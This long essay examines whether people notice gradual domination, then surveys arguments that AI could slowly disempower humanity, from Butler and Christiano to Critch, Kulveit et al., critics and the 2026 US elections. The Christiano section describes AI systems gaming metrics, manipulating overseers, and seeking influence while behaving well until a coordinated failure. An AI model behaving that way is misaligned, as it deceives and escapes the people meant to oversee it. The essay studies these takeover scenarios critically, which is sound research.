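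If people often stay silent because they don't expect others to act, explaining a slow takeover may do less than showing that it can fail. Orosz, Salamon and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the System*, provide some evidence for this from 1,175 Hungarian adults. One group read how authoritarian rule builds up through small legal changes. A second read about signs that such a regime is weakening, such as defections by insiders and public ridicule. A third read about healthy competition, a non-political topic. The researchers had predicted that reading about the gradual build-up would make people more sensitive to authoritarian rhetoric than reading about weakness would, but the reverse happened. The effects of reading about the build-up were weak and inconsistent. However, stories of collapse may simply be more gripping, and the researchers measured the effects only immediately afterwards.

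Kuran also argues that silence can turn into real ignorance. If villagers never criticise the Harts in front of their own children, those children may grow up without ever thinking of the criticism themselves. Young fishers in the Gulf of California knew little about how plentiful fish had once been for a similar reason, though nobody had frightened the older fishers into silence.

### Whether people can fail to see that they are dominated

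Social theorists have long argued about whether domination can last because the people under it do not recognise it. The sociologist Steven Lukes argued that it can in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He wrote that most studies of power look at who wins open disputes, and that some also look at who keeps disputes off the agenda. He added a third dimension, the power to shape what people want and believe so that they have no complaint to raise. He considered this the most effective kind because it leaves no conflict to observe.

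People whose complaints have been prevented look just like people who are content. Anyone who says the first group is dominated must claim to understand their interests better than they do.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) tried to answer this objection with a study of the Clear Fork Valley in the Appalachian coalfields. A London-based company had bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century, and in the 1970s it still owned the land and paid little tax on it. The inhabitants were poor and seldom protested. Gaventa traced this to a long series of defeats. People who had challenged the company or the local elite lost their jobs and homes, others stopped trying, and later generations took the company's position for granted. When outside pressure eased and new organisations appeared, residents began to organise over land, taxes and strip mining.

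The residents' protests are good evidence that they had not been content, but weaker evidence that they had failed to see who dominated them. People who had seen it all along but been afraid would have protested too.

The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia from 1978 to 1980 and concluded that poor villagers resented their position but hid this from the rich. They were polite to rich farmers in person. Among themselves, they gave the farmers insulting nicknames, accused them of meanness and quietly tried to withhold labour from those who brought in combine harvesters. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott calls what subordinates say in front of the powerful the public transcript and what they say behind their backs the hidden transcript. Outsiders usually hear only the public transcript and mistake caution for consent. Scott allowed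 that some subordinates may truly consent, such as people who expect to hold power themselves one day, and people so isolated and closely watched that they cannot talk to one another.

Lukes replied in a later edition of his book that finding hidden dissent in some places does not prove that it exists everywhere. This seems right. Scott's villagers lost harvest work within a few years to machines that their neighbours had hired, while the people of the valley had lived for about eighty years under an owner across the Atlantic. When a change is slow and its beneficiary is distant, people see less of it and have fewer occasions to talk about it, so Gaventa's explanation is more plausible in the valley than in Malaysia.

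### Evidence that could decide a case

The most useful evidence is dated records of what people said or wrote privately, such as diaries, letters, jokes and informers' reports. In Nazi Germany, exiled Social Democrats and the regime's security service both collected secret reports on what people were saying. The reports contain much grumbling about prices, shortages and local Party officials, often from people who admired Hitler. These people had noticed much of what was happening, but they were not silently opposing the dictatorship.

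Actions that require sacrifice, such as emigrating, can show what people expected even if they wrote nothing down. About 37,000 Jews left Germany in 1933. But staying shows little about what someone expected, since the diarist Victor Klemperer understood the regime and stayed.

Researchers can survey living people in a way that protects them. Suppose half the villagers receive a list of four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half receive the same list plus "The Harts have too much power". If the first half agree with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.6, about 60% of the village thinks the Harts have too much power, and nobody had to admit it. Comparing that figure with the share who say so when asked directly would show how many villagers hide their opinion.

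How people react when speaking suddenly becomes less risky can also show whether they had noticed. If the Harts lost their fortune overnight and the villagers immediately produced detailed grievances going back forty years, the villagers had probably been noticing all along. If they took months to work out what the family had done, they probably had not. But people can exaggerate their earlier opposition after a fall, just as Mayer's philologist may have exaggerated his earlier blindness. A written complaint from when the Harts were still rich would be better evidence than either kind of recollection.

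## The argument that machines could come to dominate unnoticed

In every historical case so far, the rising party was made up of people who needed other people. Ricimer needed soldiers, the East India Company needed Indian tax collectors, and the Harts need somebody to farm their land. Anyone who expects machines to come to dominate has to explain how things that people build, own and can switch off could reach that position. The usual answer, now more than 160 years old, is that people will hand over a little more each year because each step is useful.

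### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves faster than animals do, because people keep improving the ones they find useful. He thought machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that people would then live as horses and dogs do, well fed and mostly treated kindly.

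Butler described machines gaining dominance without conquest. "Day by day", he wrote, more people spend their lives tending machines and become more subservient to them. He admitted that the dependence ran both ways, since machines still needed people to build, feed and repair them. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, adding that if readers objected that this was impossible, their objection proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

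Like Bagehot's test of imagining the government without the office, this test shows only whether people depend on something, not whether it dominates them. The steam engines of 1863 had no interests of their own, so they could not dominate anyone.

In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler's satirical novel about an imaginary country, a professor makes the same argument at length. He adds that people would not notice their bondage, which would come "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", because they would get used to each small change and their desires would never clash with the machines' enough to start a fight. The plot contradicts him, since his countrymen read his book, fight a civil war over it and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

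In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a worldwide Machine for everything. They get used to each new fault until the Machine breaks down for good.

The mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), but gave a different reason for expecting machines to take control. Butler's machines come to rule because people depend on them, whereas Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outdo people in intelligence, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected loud opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and did not suggest that the change would go unnoticed.

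### Christiano on measurements that stop being reliable

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, published an influential modern version of the argument, *What failure looks like* (2019), on an internet forum. He thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to be a slow failure than the sudden attack by a malicious system that many people imagined.

His argument starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn to reduce reported crime much more easily than it can learn to prevent crime. Suppose a city trains an AI system to bring down reported crime and complaints about the police:

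1. At first the system does this by helping to catch burglars, and both numbers fall.
2. Later it finds cheaper methods, such as discouraging people from reporting crimes.
3. Officials notice and add another measure. The system improves on that one too, partly by honest means and partly not.
4. Checking the measures becomes too complicated for people, so the city automates the checking, which also needs a measurable goal.

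Christiano expected the same thing to happen in companies, investment and lawmaking. Investors would still own shares, for example, but advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was having an effect. He doubted there would be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. Many ordinary people would vaguely sense that something was wrong. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

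This is a stronger argument for an unnoticed shift than Butler's appeal to habit. A long record can correct a shifting baseline, but not if the record comes from the systems that people are trying to judge. Independent measurements would weaken the argument. Many governments ask random samples of people whether they have been victims of crime, partly because police figures miss many crimes. The city in the example could do the same, as long as people ran the survey rather than the system.

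The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence. They would behave well as long as doing so served them, and might then all fail together during a war or some other crisis. He also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order to their automated forces and nothing happens. The leaders would still have formal power, but would have lost effective power without knowing when. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people could not undo such a change. Once they had delegated the world's work to about 100 billion AI employees, almost none of the "people" doing anything would want to go back.

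### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told the story of a "production web" to show that this could happen without any system seeking power.

In the story, software companies sell an assistant that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff. Firms that refuse it fall behind. The most automated mining, construction and energy firms trade mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster that way, and eventually they need nothing from anyone else. The remaining workers retire on generous terms. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm, and even their own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. In the end the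 companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators adapt instead of falling behind, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules. The outcome is the same in every version. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off and somebody else takes the lead.

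In Critch's story, people eventually realise "with collective certainty" what the companies are doing, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. In one version, some people ask their governments to act before then, but the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war. Christiano had explained why people might fail to agree that the change was happening, and Critch added an explanation of why they might fail to stop it even if they did agree.

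### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) brought these ideas together in *Gradual Disempowerment* and gave the hypothesis its name. They cite Christiano's post and say their scenario matches a later version of the production web, described by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

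The argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. They then describe what happens if AI removes the need for people.

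**The economy.** In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. So people mostly produce things for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. AI could take over nearly all of those new tasks too. As pay shrank, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people wanted. Fewer people would train for jobs they expected AI to take, just as the village with the hired captain stopped training its young men, and this would make AI harder to do without.

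**Culture.** Ideas spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. This limit no longer holds once AI systems can also invent ideas and pass them on. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Later models were trained on text that included stories about Sydney, and even models from companies other than Microsoft could then easily imitate the character. This is weak evidence, since human journalists and users spread most of those stories.

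Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to be careful. One with automated police and weapons would have less to fear. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws, carry them out and explain existing ones.

In each domain, those who hold back lose ground to competitors. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival. The Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) applies this to countries by imagining two states that no longer need human labour. One devotes itself to the comfort of its people, and the other spends more on resources and technology. If the second grew 2 percentage points faster each year, its economy would double relative to the first every thirty-five years.

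Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three domains could make each other worse just as easily as they could keep each other in check. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades, and the resulting laws and attitudes help them earn more.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little influence. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure necessities such as land and energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Only relative disempowerment seems likely to go unnoticed for long.

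### A state that no longer needs its workers

The tax system is the clearest example of how dependence could reverse. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), tax takes about a third of the cost of employing a worker, but much less of the profit made when an AI agent does the same job. Suppose a country taxes pay at one third and profits at 15%, and its economy then doubles while AI replaces most of its workers.

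| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on pay | 20 | 6.7 |
| Tax on profits | 6 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 33.7 |
| **Share of revenue from workers** | **77%** | **20%** |

The finance minister can spend 0.5 on either a training programme that raises pay by 5% or power stations for data centres that raise profits by 5%. Before AI, the training brings in 1.0 in extra tax and the power stations bring in 0.3, so a minister who cares only about revenue chooses the training. After AI, the minister's character and the tax laws are the same, but the training brings in 0.33, less than it costs, while the power stations bring in 1.35.

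Workers' take-home pay has fallen from 40 to 13.3, but the government could still replace what they lost by doubling the tax on profits to 30%. They would then be as well off as before, but two-thirds of their income would be a payment that the government could reduce. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have protected themselves from the economy by depending more on the state while the state came to depend less on them.

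(If foreign companies own the AI, much of the profit may go abroad and the government may lose revenue. It would then depend on those companies as well.)

The real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil money and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose their reason to care about citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, services and subsidies. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so losing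 the need for taxpayers doesn't by itself end democracy. However, Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and army.

### Not seeing the shift, and not being able to stop it

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would "notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it", and answer "Not necessarily." This answer covers two possibilities. People might not see the shift, or they might see it and be unable to stop it. The reason given, that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, mostly supports the second.

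The paper offers some support for the claim that people would not notice the shift. Economic growth could mask their loss of influence, and parliaments and elections could carry on. People might also lack the concept they needed, as Darwin did when he overlooked the signs of past glaciers, because they had never known an economy that didn't need them. But these points concern the shift's effect on who rules and whether anyone can still reverse it. Contemporaries could hardly miss events such as mass dismissals, and ordinary statistics would show the trend in workers' share of income.

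Most of the paper supports the claim that people would be unable to stop the shift. Competition between firms and between states puts pressure on people even when they understand it. A manager may know that she is helping to make human managers unnecessary and still do it, because a rival will otherwise take her customers. Restrictions on AI would cost companies money, so they would look for ways around them. Countries that held back alone would fall behind the rest. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that short-sighted government can prevent action even when the problem is widely known.

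The two claims can also combine. Suppose people could reverse the shift until 2045, but the necessary laws and treaties would take ten years. If most people recognised the danger in 2038, seven years before the deadline, they would still be three years too late. The hypothesis can therefore hold even if people eventually notice the shift, provided they notice too late, as they do in Critch's story.

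Some newer work puts more emphasis on people failing to notice the shift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, and their work reflects the assistant's values more than the person's, the work can change while a person is still officially in charge. The village warden who signed whatever the Harts' steward prepared was in much the same position. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of human control until they had already ceded authority. It also calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which would make the process easier to detect.

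*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that people are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of getting it back. The second condition is irreversibility, the last of the four levels of noticing. People could see clearly that they had little influence and still not know whether the loss was permanent.

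The idea is no longer obscure. In October 2026, CBS News explained it to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The full headline's warning that this scenario "may be the hardest to stop" is about stopping it rather than noticing it.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating damage

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed a related hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a year before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The paper contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. In the "decisive" version, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe quickly and directly. In the "accumulative" version, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage, and the damage adds up until society is so fragile that one further shock brings it down.

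Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

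Kulveit and colleagues mention Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups it with theirs. But the two differ on what changes gradually and how it ends. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, influence moves from people to AI systems, possibly during a long boom and without any collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, resilience disappears, nobody has to become dominant, and everyone would notice the ending.

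Most of the earlier damage would be obvious too, since nobody could overlook unemployment on that scale. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a boiling frog, but her institutional explanation is more convincing. Separate groups of experts study discrimination, cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, each with its own methods, so dangers can build up between their fields. A regulator could understand its own field thoroughly and still miss how a problem there worsened problems elsewhere.

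Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

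### Formal models

Several papers from 2026 model parts of the argument mathematically. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes how people lose a skill by delegating it. Human ability, *H*, and the share of work delegated to AI, *D*, both run from 0 to 1. People learn by doing the work, at a rate that depends on *H* × (1 − *D*), and forget faster the more they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and also when others are delegating.

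The model has two stable states, meaning states that it returns to after a small disturbance. In one, people keep all their ability and delegate nothing, but this is stable only while *K* is below 1, the human maximum. In the other, people have lost all their ability and delegate everything, and this is stable whatever the value of *K*. Once the AI is better than the best human, even a little delegation starts to spread, at first by a factor of

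*γ*(*K* − 1)

a year, where *γ* is how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage. With *γ* = 0.5 and an AI that is 10% better, that is 5% a year. Delegation of 1% of the work would take about fourteen years to reach 2%, which few people would notice.

The loss is irreversible in the model because people with no ability can't learn. The paper compares this to bacteria that live inside other organisms, lose genes they no longer need and can't get them back. Unlike these bacteria, people can relearn a lost skill from books or from foreigners who still have it. Relearning might be slow and expensive, but the model doesn't show that it would be impossible.

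*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers one person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures her disempowerment at time *t* as

*Dis*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − *E*[*V*(*t*)],

where *V*(alone) is what she could have achieved without the adviser and *E*[*V*(*t*)] is what she can now expect to achieve with it. Both use the goals she had at the start, so the baseline can't shift.

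Suppose she could have achieved 100 alone and now achieves 120 with good advice. Her disempowerment is −20, so she has gained. But what she could be sure of achieving if the advice turned bad may have fallen from 100 to 60. She would find out only if the adviser stopped serving her interests, when her disempowerment could jump to 40. The villagers' dependence on their captain was hidden in the same way. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser gradually changes what she wants, which would be even harder for her to notice.

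AI could also improve gradually and still displace people suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which firms choose how many people and machines to use. If mixed firms do best, each firm gradually reduces its human share as AI improves. If firms do better with only people or only machines, the all-human firms can survive for years while AI improves, then all fail once the all-machine firms become cheaper. People in that industry would notice the collapse, but they could not have predicted it from earlier employment figures.

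## Whether people would notice and resist

In Butler's *Erewhon*, people notice what the machines are doing and destroy most of them. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect real people to resist too. Others doubt that such a fast change could go unnoticed, or that it would do much harm if it did.

### Feedback that works against AI

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in detail that we should expect resistance. He objects that the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as lobbying by companies that profit from automation. Feedback can also slow the process. If people who lose their jobs to automation then elect politicians who restrict it, each round of automation makes the next one harder.

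Jedlička blames this omission on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. His criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the economy, culture and the state could restrain one another. But they say little about open conflict, beyond suggesting that automated security forces could contain a revolt.

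Jedlička expects conflict because people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If enough depositors think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The political effect of layoffs depends on whom the public blames, even if the real cause was bad management. Experts already disagree publicly about AI, and some of them have money at stake. Many people also feel that AI intrudes on abilities they thought only humans had. Such beliefs can turn into movements if there are organisers and a political opening. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing an "AI-resistance movement" of people who have lost jobs or autonomy.

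He doesn't assume that everyone would resist. He cites a 2026 experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow fond of AI companions may defend them. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union's welfare states may soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how AI spreads and what people hear about it.

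Jedlička thinks that expectations of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before any technological breakthrough, whereas in most stories the breakthrough comes first. If enough people believe that a breakthrough is close, they may strike, legislate or riot, and so delay or prevent it. A prediction that machines will take over could therefore help stop that from happening. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

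This argument rules out very little. Jedlička allows that an upheaval might stop AI, but also that the authorities might ignore the unrest, or crush it and entrench the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts with little apparent warning. Nobody could say when, partly for the reasons Kuran and Granovetter gave for why protest is hard to predict. His paper gives good grounds for doubting a smooth slide into disempowerment, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

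### The machine-breakers

Jedlička's main historical evidence is the Luddites and the Swing rioters. An obvious reply is that both groups noticed how machines were affecting them but still lost.

From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke into workshops and smashed machines. Some, mainly in Lancashire, were protesting against power looms, though Jedlička describes them all this way. Workers in Nottinghamshire broke stocking frames, a machine more than two hundred years old, because employers were using them to make shoddy goods at lower wages. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their job. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers, made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. The finishers' trade largely disappeared within a generation.

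The Swing Riots began in 1830, when farm labourers in southern England started destroying threshing machines, which took away the winter work they relied on. Farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Courts tried nearly 2,000 people, hanged 19 and shipped almost 500 to Australia. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was "often short-lived". But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose 1969 history of the riots he cites, found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged these labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century.

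So the reply is right about the Luddites but only half right about Swing. The Swing labourers probably did better than the Luddites because many farmers gained little from the machines. Labour was cheap in the south, and farmers paid local taxes to support the men the machines put out of work. A cloth merchant who gave up his machines, however, would lose business to a rival who kept them. This fits well with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI to spread where anyone who refuses it loses out to competitors.

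The machine-breakers faced soldiers, constables and jurors, any of whom could have refused to act against them. Opponents of an automated state might face no one who could refuse. But opponents of AI in democracies can vote, which very few of the machine-breakers could do, and Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

Some protests over AI have already won concessions. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, struck for 148 days, partly over AI. Its new contract bars studios from making writers use AI or treating a machine's output as a writer's work. Video-game performers stopped work for more than ten months from July 2024 and won rules on consent for AI copies of their voices and movements. Other protests have been smaller. Activists held hunger strikes against AI companies in 2025, and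 some opponents have tried to sabotage AI models by planting bad training data. Jedlička accepts that none of this is big enough to halt the spread of AI.

The strikes worked because studios still needed writers and performers. In Emerson's terms, both sides depended on each other, and workers remind their employer of this by striking. If AI could replace the strikers at little cost, they could still notice what was happening but would have no way to make anyone listen. Unions may therefore have more power to set rules for AI now than they will later.

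### Change within one career

The population of Bronze Age Britain changed so slowly that nobody lived long enough to see most of it, which helped to hide the change. A shift towards AI can hardly be hidden in this way. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a student who first used it at eighteen was only twenty-two in late 2026. The pace is not slowing either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group METR that AI improvements at Anthropic were coming twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work.

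Public opinion can also move fast. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, were "a practical non-issue" in 2025, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). A year later, voters across the United States were trying to keep them out. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine that supports data centres and calls the reaction a moral panic, so it had no motive to exaggerate the extent of the opposition.

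This objection seems decisive against the idea that AI could take over too slowly for anyone to see, but it is weaker against the other ways a shift can stay hidden. The East India Company went from working for the nawab to controlling him in eight years, while he kept his title. Effective power may also shift much more slowly than AI's abilities improve, since an organisation can take years to let a system make decisions it was already able to make. And five years may be enough to make something seem normal, since Americans stopped remarking on unusually cold weather after about that long.

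Speed brings a different danger, which is that institutions may not keep up even if everybody sees what is happening. The formula for the Harts' growing wealth can show the trade-off. Suppose AI systems make a growing share of some kind of decision. People recognise the shift when the share reaches 10%, they can no longer reverse it once it passes 50%, and they need ten years to pass and enforce the necessary laws. If the decisions made by AI grow faster than those made by people by a difference *d*, the time between 10% and 50% is

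ln(9)/*d* ≈ 2.2/*d* years.

| Difference in growth | Gain felt at the halfway point, against the last five years | Time from 10% to 50% | Time to spare after a ten-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 1.5 points | 110 years | 100 years |
| 5 points a year | 3.7 points | 44 years | 34 years |
| 30 points a year | 20 points | 7 years | None; the laws come about 3 years late |

With these numbers, people run out of time if the difference is more than 22 points a year. The thresholds are invented, so they can't be used to predict a date, but the conflict between visibility and time doesn't depend on the exact figures. People have plenty of time to respond to a slow shift but little reason to do so, while a fast shift alarms everyone and may be over before they can respond.

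Some responses take much less than ten years. After the American elections of November 2026, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity, as Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Such bans are the kind of feedback that Jedlička accused others of leaving out. But companies can look for a way around a ban faster than most legislatures can pass another. Hashim also quotes Elon Musk, whose companies build AI and rockets, saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

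### Losing power without losing money

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, accepted that AI might come to dominate but questioned whether this would be so bad. He raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 January 2025, the day the paper by Kulveit and colleagues appeared there. He later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Barnett pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He thought people might likewise trade peacefully with AI systems that had different goals, and both would benefit. He added that the AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and compared them to children whom we allow to grow up and pursue their own aims.

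Barnett had made a related point in April 2024, in a forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He complained that "disempowerment" was too vague, because it could describe a world in which people received less than 1% of all income but lived very well. Kulveit and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property. Retired people live comfortably without working because they own savings and investments or receive payments from the state, and people in general could do the same. Turner replied that AI systems would presumably manage capital better than people, and so would eventually own all of it.

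Both could be right. Suppose people own 100 units of wealth, which grow by 2% a year after their spending, and AI systems own 1 unit, which grows by 10%. After a century, people own about 724 units and the AI systems about 13,800. People are about seven times as rich, but their share of the total has fallen from 99% to 5%. They would still be comfortable if the price of what they need had not risen as fast as their wealth. The prices of land and energy might have risen faster, because much richer buyers would be bidding for them.

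Their comfort would also depend on the AI systems respecting their property. Barnett expected the law to ensure this, since it already protects individuals who are far weaker than the rest of humanity combined. It does, but partly because everyone else is individually weak too and wants the same protection. Turner asked in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Even among humans, weaker groups have often fared badly against stronger ones. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. Retired people are also safer than Barnett's comparison implies, since those who make and enforce the laws have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

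The history of the aristocrats supports Barnett for a generation or so, since British peers kept their wealth for longer than their power. But they kept it because Parliament chose not to take more, and Russian nobles lost both in 1917. The people who displaced the British peers were also human, wanted country houses and titles, and often married into the old families.

If Barnett's argument is correct, an unnoticed shift is less frightening but also more likely, because people whose incomes rise every year have less reason to ask who is making the decisions.

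### What American voters noticed

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 showed whether voters would act on such feelings. The polls seem to disagree sharply. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, collected several polls taken before the vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes one taken afterwards by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, gives the figure from NBC's exit poll.

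| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| Cygnal, after the vote | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

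The first three questions make people choose one issue, while the exit pollsters let voters say that several issues mattered. Worries about AI also overlap with other worries. Reason notes that voters objected to data centres mainly because they feared higher electricity bills, and a voter with that fear might well name the cost of living as her top issue.

The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres. By Mills's count, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to review such projects more closely. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities, including most Republicans, did not want one in their community.

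Nationally, AI was one issue among many. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale calls it "a newly prominent issue" and says candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a figure of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. But Reason reports that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests, and these figures give little reason to doubt him.

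The campaign also provided some evidence on the fear that AI companies would use their wealth to buy political protection. By Gage's figures, groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted AI made safer or more tightly controlled spent $44.4 million. The industry's side did poorly. Hashim thought this made strong federal legislation much more likely, perhaps including compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, though the president would still have to sign it. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. These events don't suggest that money has made voters complacent, but this was only one election, and the companies can afford to spend far more.

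Voters had noticed events, such as a data centre planned for the edge of town, and many had also noticed a trend. Young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, that they were afraid of going into debt to learn skills that AI would make useless.

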